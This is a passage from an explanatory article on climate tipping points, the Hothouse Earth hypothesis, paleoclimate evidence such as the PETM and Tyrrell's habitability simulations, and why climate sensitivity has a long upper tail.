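The table gives the 2022 estimates, with ranges in brackets, and the revisions in the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), written by 160 people from 23 countries. The revised figures come from the report's summary, Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*. Human activity had warmed the world by 1.37 °C by 2025.

| System | Threshold, 2022 (°C) | Threshold, 2025 (°C) | Years to unfold | Effect on global temperature (°C) |
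|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) | 1.2 | 10 | Negligible |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | About 1.5 | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | +0.13 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | About 1.5 | 2,000 (500–13,000) | +0.05 |
| Permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | About 1.5 | 200 (100–300) | +0.04 per degree of warming by 2100, +0.11 by 2300 |
| Sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | About 1.5 | 10 (5–50) | −0.5 |
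| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | Below 2 with deforestation | 100 (50–200) | +0.1 (partial loss) to +0.2 (total) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | About 2 | 50 (15–300) | −0.5 |
| Permafrost, collapse | 4.0 (3.0–6.0) | No separate figure | 50 (10–300) | +0.2 to +0.4 |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | No figure | 20 (10–100) | +0.6 |
| East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 (5.0–10.0) | No figure | Over 10,000 | +0.6 |

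**Ice sheets.** As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In two models that Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite, the threshold is about 1.5 °C of warming, and in a third it is 2.7 °C. A fourth, which simulated the ice and the atmosphere together, had no threshold for complete collapse, but some of the loss became irreversible at 2 to 2.5 °C.

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes down inland. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the rock and starts to float. When this line retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster, which makes the line retreat further still. At Thwaites Glacier, the grounding line was about 30 km from a ridge on the sea floor and retreating by about 1 km a year. Armstrong McKay and colleagues thought the glacier's eventual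 collapse might already be inevitable.

**Atlantic circulation.** The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. The sinking draws more salty water north, and the salt keeps the water dense enough to sink. Warming weakens this loop by heating the surface and adding fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice. If too little water sinks, less salt arrives and the circulation can shut down.

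In the simulations that Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed, the AMOC collapsed in three runs of one model, at 1.4 to 1.9 °C of warming, and in two runs of another, at 2.2 to 2.5 °C. The other models showed a gradual decline. The IPCC considers a collapse this century unlikely, but it also considers the models too stable, and the models leave out meltwater from Greenland. Global Tipping Points now gives a threshold of about 2 °C but adds that the chance of collapse remains uncertain because there are few relevant models and observations. The sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas, south of Greenland, can stop within a decade without the whole AMOC collapsing.

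**Permafrost.** Frozen northern soils hold about 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon, and some of it escapes when they thaw. Most of this thaw is gradual and has no threshold. Abrupt thaw, which does have a threshold, can occur where the soil contains a lot of ice. The ground collapses and exposes deep carbon all at once, which adds about 50% to the emissions from gradual thaw.

A third possibility is that microbes in carbon-rich soil generate enough heat to thaw the surrounding ground by themselves. This "compost bomb" could release 125 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon within decades or centuries. Armstrong McKay and colleagues have low confidence in its warming threshold.

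**Amazon rainforest.** Moisture that the trees return to the air supplies about a third of the basin's rainfall, and up to 70% in some parts. Losing forest dries the forest that remains, and fire speeds up the loss. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the forest could exist either as rainforest or as something more like savanna. Losing that part would release about 30 billion tonnes of carbon, equal to three years of fossil fuel emissions. Recent climate models rarely simulate such a dieback, but they underestimate how many trees are already dying. The two thresholds in the table are not directly comparable, because the 2022 figure assumes no deforestation and people had already cleared about 17% of the forest.

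**Coral reefs.** Overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, and many then die. IFLScience's *Earth Breaches Its First Climate Tipping Point* reports a 2025 estimate that puts the threshold at 1.2 °C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C, so the world has probably crossed it. The bleaching of 2023 to 2025 was the worst on record. Reefs have almost no effect on the global temperature.

**Sea ice.** Arctic summer ice has no tipping point, but winter ice might. In some models the winter ice collapses abruptly once warming passes about 4.5 °C, and losing it would add about 0.6 °C of warming, as much as losing the whole East Antarctic ice sheet. Antarctic sea ice may have a tipping point too. Global Tipping Points suggests that tipping could already be under way there, but describes this as highly uncertain.

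### Adding up the warming

These figures allow a rough test of whether tipping could replace human emissions as the cause of warming. Suppose people hold warming at 2 °C, not counting what tipping adds, and the 2022 central estimates are right. Greenland would eventually contribute 0.13 °C, West Antarctica 0.05 °C, abrupt permafrost thaw about 0.2 °C and the loss of mountain glaciers 0.08 °C. Together they would add a little under 0.5 °C, but only about 0.1 °C of that by 2100, because the ice sheets melt so slowly.

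The world would then be at 2.5 °C. The chain would stop there, because the next system that would warm the planet, the low-lying basins of East Antarctica, has a threshold of 3 °C.

More initial warming triggers more tipping points. Starting from 3.5 °C, the East Antarctic basins and the Amazon tip as well, and the total added warming rises to 0.6 or 0.7 °C. That pushes warming past 4 °C, where the permafrost collapses and forest spreads north over the tundra. The forest adds warming because trees absorb more sunlight than snowy tundra does, and this outweighs the cooling from the carbon they store. The temperature ends up between about 4.5 and 4.8 °C, below the 6.3 °C at which Arctic winter ice would tip.

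Both sums leave out the systems that cool the planet. A shutdown of the AMOC would lower the global temperature by about 0.5 °C, and so would a shutdown of sinking in the Labrador and Irminger Seas, although the two effects may overlap. Dieback along the southern edge of the northern conifer forest would lower it by another 0.18 °C, because open snow reflects more light than trees do. The 2025 revisions lower the AMOC's threshold from 4 °C to about 2 °C, so much of this cooling would start at a lower level of warming. At 2 °C, tipping could therefore leave the global average temperature slightly lower than it would otherwise be, at least for the centuries before the ice sheets melt.

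The result is worse under pessimistic assumptions. If every threshold lay at the bottom of its 2022 range and none of the cooling occurred, a world held at 3.3 °C would lose its permafrost and its Amazon rainforest, warm past 4.5 °C, lose its Arctic winter ice, warm past 5 °C, lose the East Antarctic ice sheet and end up at nearly 6 °C. For part of that rise, warming would sustain itself, with each loss causing enough warming to trigger the next without further emissions.

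That outcome requires many unlikely things to happen at once, and the last step alone takes more than 10,000 years. The chain of tipping would also end, because the systems in the inventory that warm the planet add up to about 2.5 °C at most and none can tip twice. However, most of the 2022 estimates of their effects on temperature have low confidence, and the list may be incomplete. The most serious omission is the break-up of stratocumulus clouds, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues consider too uncertain to include. They estimate that it would happen beyond about 6 °C of warming, close to where the pessimistic chain ends.

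### The Hothouse Earth hypothesis

Will Steffen, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the Hothouse Earth hypothesis in 2018, in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*. According to the World Resources Institute's *Why Positive Climate Feedbacks Are So Bad*, the hypothesis is that fossil fuel burning and deforestation could set off a cascade of feedbacks that keeps warming the planet after the emissions end. Much of this warming would come after 2100.

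Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, including Rockström, restated the hypothesis in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* in February 2026. They dedicated the paper to Steffen, who died in 2023. They distinguish a hothouse state, the very hot climate with much higher seas that might exist in the far future, from a hothouse trajectory, the path that commits the planet to substantially higher temperatures even if people later cut emissions. The world could be on the trajectory long before it resembled the state, and they argue that avoiding the trajectory is far easier than leaving it.

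The proposed mechanism is a tipping cascade, in which one system pushes another past its threshold. Some links operate through global temperature, as in the sums above, and others are more direct. In Ripple and colleagues' example, Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet melt, so the planet reflects less sunlight. The meltwater weakens the AMOC, which shifts the tropical rain belts and dries parts of the Amazon. The forest dies back and releases carbon, and the world warms further.

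Global Tipping Points assessed 20 such links and found that most are destabilising and 45% involve the AMOC. But there is little evidence that cascades have actually occurred. Abrams and colleagues recall that the report's first edition, in 2023, reached the same conclusion. Some links are stabilising. In the supplement to their paper, Ripple and colleagues cite recent evidence that a weaker AMOC would bring more rain to the southern Amazon, partly offsetting the drying that warming causes there. Meltwater from West Antarctica may also help to stabilise the AMOC.

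Direct links make tipping more likely at a given temperature, but they do not by themselves make the final warming much larger, because that depends on how much each system contributes. With the 2022 figures, the example cascade adds almost no net warming. An Arctic without summer ice adds about 0.25 °C, Greenland 0.13 and the Amazon 0.1 to 0.2, while the collapse of the AMOC subtracts 0.5. The cooling would also come first, since the AMOC can collapse within decades. Ripple and colleagues list the AMOC's effect on global temperature as undetermined, rather than cooling, because a collapse would affect living things in so many ways. It would also weaken natural carbon sinks. This is a fair reason to distrust the −0.5 °C, but it doesn't account for the large warming that a hothouse would need.

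Their case for large warming rests more on climate sensitivity. They argue that ECS could exceed 4.5 °C, and that a doubling of CO2 might eventually cause about 8 °C of warming when the slow feedbacks of ice sheets and vegetation are included. The 8 °C figure comes from a reconstruction of the past 485 million years. If it applied to the present climate and CO2 stayed at its 2025 concentration, the world would eventually warm by almost 5 °C. The tipping inventory gives far less warming, so either it omits important processes or the 8 °C figure does not apply to today's Earth.

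### The dispute over missing processes

Climate models do not project a hothouse trajectory at the levels of warming that governments are planning for. But in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, most models showed continued warming if emissions ended only after the world had passed about 2 °C, so this objection weakens as the world gets hotter. Ripple and colleagues do not simulate a hothouse trajectory. Their diagram of the Earth rolling from a cool valley into a hot one is a sketch, and they write that science "doesn't have a precise answer" to whether the world is now at risk of entering such a trajectory.

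Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the models omit the processes that matter, and the models do leave some out. *Warming-Induced Emissions* (Abernethy and Poulter, 2026) looked at the 11 Earth system models used in the latest IPCC assessment. Two included permafrost and five included wildfire, but none included the extra methane that wetlands, lakes and rivers emit as the climate warms.

*Projected amplification of global warming by warming-induced greenhouse gas emissions* (September 2026), by Sam Abernethy, Ben Poulter and eight colleagues, estimates how much warming these four sources would add. The news coverage was alarming. Gizmodo's *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse* (2026) called the findings "staggering", and Poulter's organisation, Spark Climate Solutions, titled its explainer "Warming Is Starting to Feed Itself".

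Monteverde, Abernethy and colleagues (2026), in *Future warming-induced emissions are substantial and poorly constrained*, describe the method in an earlier conference abstract. They used published relationships between global temperature and emissions for wetlands, fresh water and wildfires, and existing projections for permafrost. They ran a simple climate model, MAGICC, under three emissions scenarios, calculated how much the four sources would emit at the resulting temperatures, and ran the model again with those emissions added.

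In the published study, the four sources add 0.2 to 0.4 °C by 2100, depending on the scenario. Permafrost accounts for half of the extra emissions, as the co-author Christina Schädel says in Common Dreams' *'A Wake-Up Call'* (2026). Gizmodo reports that about 0.2 °C would come even if people reached net-zero emissions. As a share of the warming after 2020, the increase is as follows:

| Scenario | Increase in post-2020 warming | One standard deviation |
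|---|---|---|
| Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | 30% | ±30 points |
| Middle (SSP2-4.5) | 25% | ±15 points |
| Higher (SSP4-6.0) | 20% | ±10 points |

These percentages can be converted into gains. The fast feedbacks, with a gain of 0.6, multiply the warming from CO2 by 2.5. If natural emissions increase that warming by 25%, the multiplier rises to about 3.1, a combined gain of 0.68. An increase of 60%, one standard deviation above the estimate for the low scenario, gives a gain of 0.75. Either increase would make climate goals much harder to meet, but both gains are below 1, so Spark's title describes amplified warming, not self-sustaining warming.

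The percentage also falls as human emissions rise, whereas one would expect it to increase near a point where natural emissions could take over. The fall may be partly because the four sources are still responding to past warming, and this response is large relative to the small further warming in a low-emissions scenario.

The uncertainty is considerable. The preliminary estimate in the conference abstract was 0.2 ± 0.1 °C for the low scenario and 0.5 ± 0.1 °C for the higher one. The published estimate has a smaller difference between scenarios and an error of ± 0.2 °C. The study stops at 2100, but permafrost will continue to thaw long after that. The four separate effects add up to more than the combined one, because each extra tonne of CO2 or methane traps less heat than the last. WRI instead expects that feedbacks acting together could cause much more warming than their sum. That can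 happen when the overall gain is already high, but at the strengths estimated here the compounding is modest.

Another study, published in January 2026, added abrupt permafrost thaw and wildfire to a full Earth system model. *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2026), from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative (ICCI), which campaigns to protect the world's ice, reports that this shrank the carbon budget by 25% for 1.5 °C and 17% for 2 °C. The carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before the world reaches a given temperature. The two processes reinforce each other. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *Unaccounted emissions from abrupt permafrost thaw and wildfires* explains that fire burns off the plant matter that insulates the frozen ground.

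Critics of the models are right that forecasts leave out some warming, but researchers who added the missing processes found tenths of a degree of extra warming this century and a smaller carbon budget. A hothouse would need either much stronger feedbacks than these or processes that nobody has yet quantified. Ripple and colleagues make a separate argument for precaution. They say that people should cut emissions before finding out where the thresholds are, because the thresholds are uncertain and the changes are hard to undo.

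### Harm that needs no extra warming

The warming that tipping points add is a poor guide to how much damage they would do. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would together add less than 0.2 °C, but Global Tipping Points warns that parts of the polar ice sheets may already have crossed thresholds that commit the world to several metres of sea-level rise, affecting hundreds of millions of people.

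A collapse of the AMOC would lower the global average temperature and still be a disaster. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that parts of the North Atlantic region would cool by 4 to 10 °C. The monsoons of Africa and Asia would weaken, and the Southern Hemisphere would warm. These changes partly cancel in the global average, but farmers would have to cope with the changes in their own region. The loss of coral reefs has little effect on global temperature, though hundreds of millions of people depend on reefs for their living.

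Some of this harm is avoidable even after warming passes a threshold. An ice sheet responds so slowly that it may survive if the temperature comes back down within decades. Reefs respond within years, so they don't have that much time. The peak temperature matters most for fast systems, while slow ones depend more on how long warming stays above the threshold and on the final temperature. Ripple and colleagues cite a model of linked tipping systems in which a temporary overshoot raised the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with no overshoot.

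Global Tipping Points therefore recommends bringing warming back below 1.5 °C by 2100 and below 1 °C in the longer run. Even if warming levelled off at 2 °C, it would still be above the central estimates of the tipping thresholds for both ice sheets. In past warm periods between ice ages, when the world was no more than 1.5 to 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, sea level was as much as 10 to 13 metres higher than it is now.

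## Whether past climates show an upper limit

The Earth has been far hotter than it is today, at times with several times as much CO2 in the air, and its oceans never boiled away. Many people conclude that a runaway greenhouse cannot happen now either, and Goldblatt and colleagues made a similar argument from the hot Eocene. This is a good argument against a runaway greenhouse, but much weaker evidence that warming would stop at a safe level, because the hottest climates on record were about 20 °C warmer than the present one.

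### How hot the Earth has been

Scientists estimate ancient temperatures from proxies, such as the proportions of oxygen isotopes in fossil shells, which depend on the temperature of the water the shells grew in. Suitable fossils survive in only some places, so *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature* (Judd, Tierney and colleagues, 2024) filled the gaps by combining proxies for sea-surface temperature with climate simulations. The researchers divided the past 485 million years into 85 intervals and took 80 simulations for each, with various CO2 levels. They calculated the proxy values each simulation implied and adjusted the simulated climates to fit the measured values.

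The resulting global average ranges from 11 °C in the recent ice ages to 36 °C about 90 million years ago, in the Cretaceous. Today's average is about 15 °C, and climates as cold as this make up only 13% of the record. Researchers have long debated whether a natural thermostat caps the temperature of the tropics. Judd and colleagues found that the tropical average varied from 22 to 42 °C, which rules out a fixed cap.

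Their record also shows no sign that feedbacks weaken in hot climates. Each doubling of CO2 came with about 8 °C of warming, in cold and hot climates alike. If feedbacks weakened as the planet warmed, as the S-curve argument supposes, doublings in hot climates should have come with less warming. Ripple and colleagues cite this 8 °C figure. It includes slow feedbacks and the effects of any changes in the sun, the continents and other greenhouse gases that coincided with the changes in CO2, so it is not an ECS. The relationship disappears in the Mesozoic era, which contains the hottest interval in the record. Proxies put CO2 at only about 775 ppm in that interval, so either something else heated the planet or the CO2 proxies are wrong.

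CO2 reached around 1,500 ppm in the warm early Eocene and about 2,500 ppm during a brief warming just before it. Burning fossil fuels could raise CO2 to about 2,800 ppm, so the Earth has already been through nearly the whole range that it could produce.

Popp and colleagues simulated an ocean planet on which warming began to sustain itself at 300 kelvin. The Earth must be more stable than that planet, because it spent millions of years above 300 kelvin, averaging 309 in the hottest interval in the record, without jumping to 330. But in two other models, the range of very high sensitivity began at 310 to 315 kelvin, just above any temperature in the record.

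The intervals last almost six million years on average, so short hot spells do not appear unless researchers treat them separately. The reconstruction is also warmer and more variable than earlier ones. In a commentary on it, *Hot and cold Earth through time*, Mills (2024) notes major disagreements about whether the planet has cooled over the long run.

### The Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum

The best-studied of the short hot spells is the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), about 56 million years ago. The world was already hot and had no large ice sheets when it began. Tierney, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial patterns of climate change across the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, estimate that the global average temperature rose by 5.6 °C, from 28.5 to 34.1 °C. The polar regions warmed by about 8 °C and the low latitudes by about 5 °C.

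*Long- and short-term coupling of sea surface temperature and atmospheric CO2* (Harper, Hönisch and colleagues, 2024) uses the chemistry of fossil plankton from the Pacific to estimate that CO2 slightly more than doubled during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, from about 1,185 to 2,473 ppm. That took about 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon, as much as people would emit in 500 years at today's rate. Other estimates of the carbon released differ widely. *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from about 2,500 to 13,000 billion tonnes, released over 3,000 to 20,000 years.

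Much of the carbon probably came from volcanic activity in the North Atlantic, where magma also heated sediments rich in organic matter. Harper and colleagues conclude from carbon isotopes that methane or organic carbon contributed. If warming released some of that methane or carbon from soils, plants or the sea floor, a carbon-cycle feedback made the event larger.

The size of the warming shows how strong the other feedbacks were. Tierney and colleagues calculate an ECS of 6.5 °C for the PETM, with a 95% range of 5.7 to 7.4 °C. Dividing a forcing of 4 watts per square metre by 6.5 gives a λ of about −0.6, which means a gain of about 0.8 with today's Planck response. Harper and colleagues' later CO2 estimates imply about 5.3 °C per doubling if CO2 caused all the warming. Both figures are above the IPCC's range for the present climate. The warming stopped, so the gain was still below 1 at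 34 °C, but it was closer to 1 than it is now. The PETM is therefore poor evidence that feedbacks weaken as the climate warms, though it is good evidence that warming ends.

During the PETM, CO2 rose through the whole range (1,200 to 1,750 ppm) in which the main simulations lose their stratocumulus clouds. Schneider's team found that losing the clouds alone caused 8 °C of warming, which is more than the PETM's entire warming. Either the real effect is smaller or the clouds had already gone before the PETM began.

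### How long the recovery took

The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum lasted 170,000 to 200,000 years, and the climate and the carbon cycle barely recovered during the first 70,000 to 100,000. The burial of organic matter in sediments and the weathering of rock eventually removed the carbon from the air, although researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

In *Loss of vegetation functions during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, Rogger, Korasidis and colleagues (2025) tested whether struggling plants caused the delay. They simulated the world's vegetation while CO2 jumped from 680 to 1,590 ppm and the land warmed by 8 °C. (Their CO2 levels are lower than those of Harper and colleagues.) In some runs plants evolved almost at once to suit the new climate, and in others they closed only 1% of the gap every 10,000 years. The researchers also varied how far seeds could spread.

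When simulated plants evolved quickly, they soon stored more carbon than before the warming. When they evolved slowly, land carbon stayed low for up to 100,000 years, even when seeds travelled as far as the fossil record allows. Fossil pollen from Wyoming and the North Sea fits slow evolution better. Palms and ferns replaced many of the tall trees at both sites, and the forests returned only as the climate cooled. In the Arctic, by contrast, forests recovered quickly or even grew taller.

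Plants also speed up weathering, so their decline weakened a second process that removes CO2. In the simulations, this delayed the increase in weathering by up to 50,000 years. Productivity fell only when the land warmed by more than about 4 °C, and the threshold may be higher today because the world is cooler now than it was before that warming. The simulations show how a large warming can damage the processes that would otherwise reverse it. They do not provide an estimate of the extra warming caused by the plants' decline, because the climate in the model could not respond to the lost carbon.

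### A bounded warming with a mass extinction

The most severe extinction known happened about 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, when huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia released carbon into the air. Judd and colleagues find a pulse of warming immediately afterwards. Temperatures stayed below those later reached in the Cretaceous, and no runaway greenhouse followed. The planet's stabilising feedbacks succeeded if the only test is whether warming had an upper limit, but they did not prevent the extinction.

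The Cretaceous was hotter and had no extinction on this scale at its peak, so temperature alone cannot explain the deaths. *Massive release of predominantly magmatic carbon drove an Early Jurassic hyperthermal* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking the major extinctions most strongly to rapid changes in seawater temperature and acidity. It also compares how fast carbon entered the air in several events, in billions of tonnes a year.

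| Event | Carbon release | Effect on life |
|---|---|---|
| Present emissions | About 11 | |
| End-Permian, 252 million years ago | About 5 at its peak | Severe losses |
| PETM, 56 million years ago | 0.6 to 1.7 | More limited turnover |
| Toarcian warming, 183 million years ago | 0.16 at its peak | Damage to marine life |

People now emit carbon about twice as fast as at the end-Permian peak and at least six times as fast as during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum. However, geologists can usually estimate only average rates over thousands of years for ancient events, which may have included shorter, faster bursts. People have also emitted carbon at the present rate only for decades, so the total they have released is still much smaller than in either event.

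### What is different now

How fast CO2 is released has little effect on the final temperature at a given CO2 level. It does affect how much CO2 builds up and how well living things cope. Chen and colleagues estimate that volcanoes and other sources released about 18,000 billion tonnes of carbon during the Toarcian warming, three times the PETM total given by Harper and colleagues. Yet CO2 rose by only about 800 ppm, compared with 1,300 ppm in the PETM, probably because weathering and the burial of organic matter had more time to remove the carbon. The two estimates come from different methods, however.

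Plants also had more time in the past. Rogger and colleagues report that species shifted their ranges by 650 to 1,500 km in about 10,000 years during the PETM, or 65 to 150 metres a year. To keep up with present climate change, plants would have to move more than 1,000 metres a year, across land that farms and cities have broken up.

The sun was also dimmer during past hot climates. It has brightened by about 4.2% in 485 million years, which adds 9.8 watts per square metre if the planet's reflectivity stays the same, nearly as much as two and a half doublings of CO2. The increase since the PETM is only about 1.1 watts, or just over a quarter of a doubling. A given amount of CO2 should therefore produce a somewhat hotter planet now, and the oldest hot climates are the least reliable guide to what the Earth can withstand.

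Judd and colleagues found that the Palaeozoic era, before the Mesozoic, was as warm as the past 66 million years, even though the sun was dimmer and CO2 was no higher. Land covered only about 15% of the globe at the start of that era, half as much as today, and dark ocean absorbs more sunlight than land. That explains part of the warmth, and more methane or fewer reflective clouds might explain the rest. The position of the continents also mattered. About 445 million years ago, large ice sheets existed at a global average temperature of 21 °C because a huge southern continent had very cold winters. The same global temperature can evidently come with very different local conditions, so past climates can't be treated as forecasts of future ones.

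The largest gap in the argument is that a planet can support life without suiting the people living on it now. During the PETM, large parts of the continents averaged more than 45 °C in their warmest month. Photosynthesis falls steeply above that temperature even in desert plants, and leaves suffer permanent damage above about 50 °C. But few places were too hot all year round, and Judd and colleagues think ecosystems could still thrive across large regions, including high latitudes, mountains, coasts and the rainy parts of South America and India.

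Forests and animals survived by moving, or by dying out in some regions and persisting in others. Farmers and city dwellers cannot do this without abandoning land, buildings and ports. People developed agriculture and built every city in one of the cold climates that make up 13% of the record, when ice sheets held water that would otherwise be in the sea. The survival of palms in Wyoming 56 million years ago does not show that such a climate would support the present population.

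### Why people would see a stable past in any case

The Earth has had liquid water for three to four billion years, while the sun has grown about 30% brighter. In the 1990s researchers calculated that a lasting imbalance of 25% between the carbon entering and leaving the air and ocean would freeze the oceans within a few million years or boil them away within tens of millions. Neither happened, so many scientists infer that a strong stabilizing feedback has operated throughout that time, with rock weathering as the leading candidate.

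Observer selection weakens this inference. People took billions of years to evolve, so they could only find themselves on a planet that had stayed habitable for that long. They would see the same unbroken record whether stabilizing feedbacks or luck had kept the planet habitable.

Suppose that 1,000 planets have a good thermostat and a 90% chance of staying habitable, while 100,000 have a poor one and a 1% chance. About 900 planets with a good thermostat and 1,000 with a poor one would stay habitable. More than half of the planets with observers would then have a poor thermostat, but their inhabitants would look back on the same long record of stability as those on planets with a good one. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, the oceanographer Toby Tyrrell writes that cosmologists accept this kind of reasoning but Earth scientists almost never mention it.

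### Tyrrell's 100,000 planets

Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, used a simulation to separate luck from stability. Only the surface temperature of each planet changes. The model randomly sets how fast the planet tends to warm or cool at 2 to 20 temperatures between −10 and 60 °C, and interpolates between them. Some planets have wide stable zones, and others have zones of runaway heating or cooling. Each planet also has a slow random trend that represents changes such as a brightening star.

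Tyrrell simulated each of 100,000 planets 100 times, with a new starting temperature and new random shocks each time. The shocks represent events such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. In three billion years, a typical planet has about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C and two or three of around 32 °C. A run fails as soon as the temperature leaves the habitable range.

In simulations of 100,000 planets, each run 100 times, the planet stayed habitable in only 1.45% of runs. Of these planets, 8,710 stayed habitable at least once, and just one did so every time. About 4,500 of the successful planets survived fewer than ten of their runs, according to the University of Southampton (2020). Luck alone was not enough, since a test planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs. A test planet with ideal stabilising feedbacks never failed.

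The most useful figure for judging the Earth is the 39% chance that a planet which survived once would survive again. That is about 27 times the chance for a planet picked at random, so a long habitable past is evidence of stabilising feedbacks, although the survivor would still probably fail if its history ran again.

Tyrrell tried 37 variations of the model, and both luck and stability played a part in all of them. The geologist Dave Waltham, who had also argued that the Earth was lucky, told Eos that this may look circular, because Tyrrell built both into the model. That is a fair criticism of the general conclusion. How much luck the Earth needed depends on how common effective stabilising feedbacks are among real planets, which nobody knows. The standard version of the model also gives planets no bias towards stability, although the Planck response has a stabilising effect on all real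 planets.

The 39% refers to another three billion years of shocks, so it is not the chance that the climate will stay stable this century. Observer selection hides only disasters that would have kept people from evolving. It gives no reason to expect such a disaster now, and it casts much less doubt on measurements of how the climate responded to events that life survived.

### Evidence that does not depend on survival

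Geologists can test for the weathering thermostat directly by checking whether weathering sped up when the planet warmed. People would still be here to study the rocks if they had shown no change, so observer selection does not explain away a positive result. Osmium isotopes in ancient sediments provide one such test because they record how much weathered continental rock reached the sea. Chen and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that weathering increased by 200 to 500% during the Toarcian warming. In their own simulation, the increase removed about 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

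Other evidence is less favourable to the idea of a weathering thermostat. Tyrrell points out that weathering does not appear to have slowed as the planet cooled over the past 66 million years, and that in some places it depends heavily on how fast erosion exposes fresh rock. Some researchers attribute the recovery from the PETM to the burial of organic carbon rather than to weathering. The direct evidence therefore supports a thermostat, but its strength is uncertain. Even in the Toarcian case, where weathering seems to have responded strongly, the disturbance to the carbon cycle lasted about 300,000 years.

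## How uncertain climate sensitivity is

Warming during the PETM implies an ECS of about 6.5 °C, more than twice the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C for the present climate. Estimates for the present climate also differ, with central values published since 2022 ranging from 2.2 to 4.9 °C. Most of these estimates have a wider uncertainty range above the central value than below it, largely for arithmetical reasons.

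### Why the high end is harder to rule out

ECS equals −F/λ. Because λ is in the denominator, underestimating its strength changes ECS more than overestimating it by the same amount. The table uses a forcing (F) of 4 watts per square metre.

| Feedback parameter λ | Gain f | ECS (°C) | TCR (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.7 | 0.47 | 2.35 | 1.52 |
| −1.3 | 0.60 | 3.08 | 1.79 |
| −0.9 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.17 |

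λ weakens by 0.4 from each row to the next. The first step adds 0.7 °C to the ECS and the second adds 1.4 °C. Another step of the same size, to −0.5, would add 3.6 °C and bring the ECS to 8 °C. Such unlikely but very high values form the upper tail of the distribution.

TCR rises much more slowly because the ocean delays part of the warming. In the last column, TCR = F/(0.94 − λ), where 0.94 is the assumed ocean heat uptake in watts per square metre for each degree of warming. At a λ of −0.5, the TCR would be only 2.8 °C. Two planets with very different final temperatures can therefore warm at similar rates for decades, which makes recent warming a weak test of the highest ECS values.

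Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, worked out how this affects a whole probability distribution. They assumed that uncertainty in the gain, f, follows a symmetric bell curve, and converted each value of f into a warming with the formula 1.2/(1 − f). In one example the curve has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of climate models at the time. About two-thirds of the probability lies between gains of 0.52 and 0.78, which correspond to warming of 2.5 and 5.5 °C. The median warming is 3.4 °C, and the 95% range is 2.0 to 12.6 °C.

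Their formula for the probability density of a warming ΔT is:

h(ΔT) = [1/(σ√(2π))] × (1.2/ΔT²) × exp{−½ [(1 − m − 1.2/ΔT)/σ]²}

Here m is the mean of the gain and σ is its standard deviation. At very high temperatures the exponential part hardly changes, so the density falls only as 1/ΔT², far more slowly than a bell curve. The thickness of the far tail depends on how much of the original curve's probability lies at gains just below 1.

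Roe and Baker found that this formula was a good fit to published distributions that other groups had obtained in very different ways, including one from about 5,700 climate model runs. A long upper tail appears whenever the feedbacks are strongly positive and somewhat uncertain, even without chaos or any special behaviour of clouds.

They also concluded, more controversially, that better knowledge of the feedbacks would barely narrow the range of ECS. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, traced this to Roe and Baker's use of the standard deviation to measure uncertainty in the gain, but the probability of landing between 4.5 and 8 °C to measure uncertainty in the warming. That probability is a poor measure of spread because narrowing the distribution moves some outcomes below 4.5 °C and brings others into the interval from above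 8 °C. The next table shows the effect, with the mean gain kept at 0.65.

| Standard deviation of f | Chance of 4.5–8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C | Width of the middle half (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 16% | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 2% | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 5% | Below 0.1% | 0.7 |

The chances of more than 8 °C include the cases where the gain is 1 or higher. Halving the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the first probability unchanged, but more than halves the spread and removes most of the risk of extreme warming. Roe and Baker had themselves noted that the chance of exceeding 8 °C falls steadily. Hannart and colleagues accept the other half of the argument, that a high gain magnifies errors. At a gain of 0.65, the uncertainty in ECS is nearly ten times the uncertainty in f.

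### Starting assumptions and straight lines

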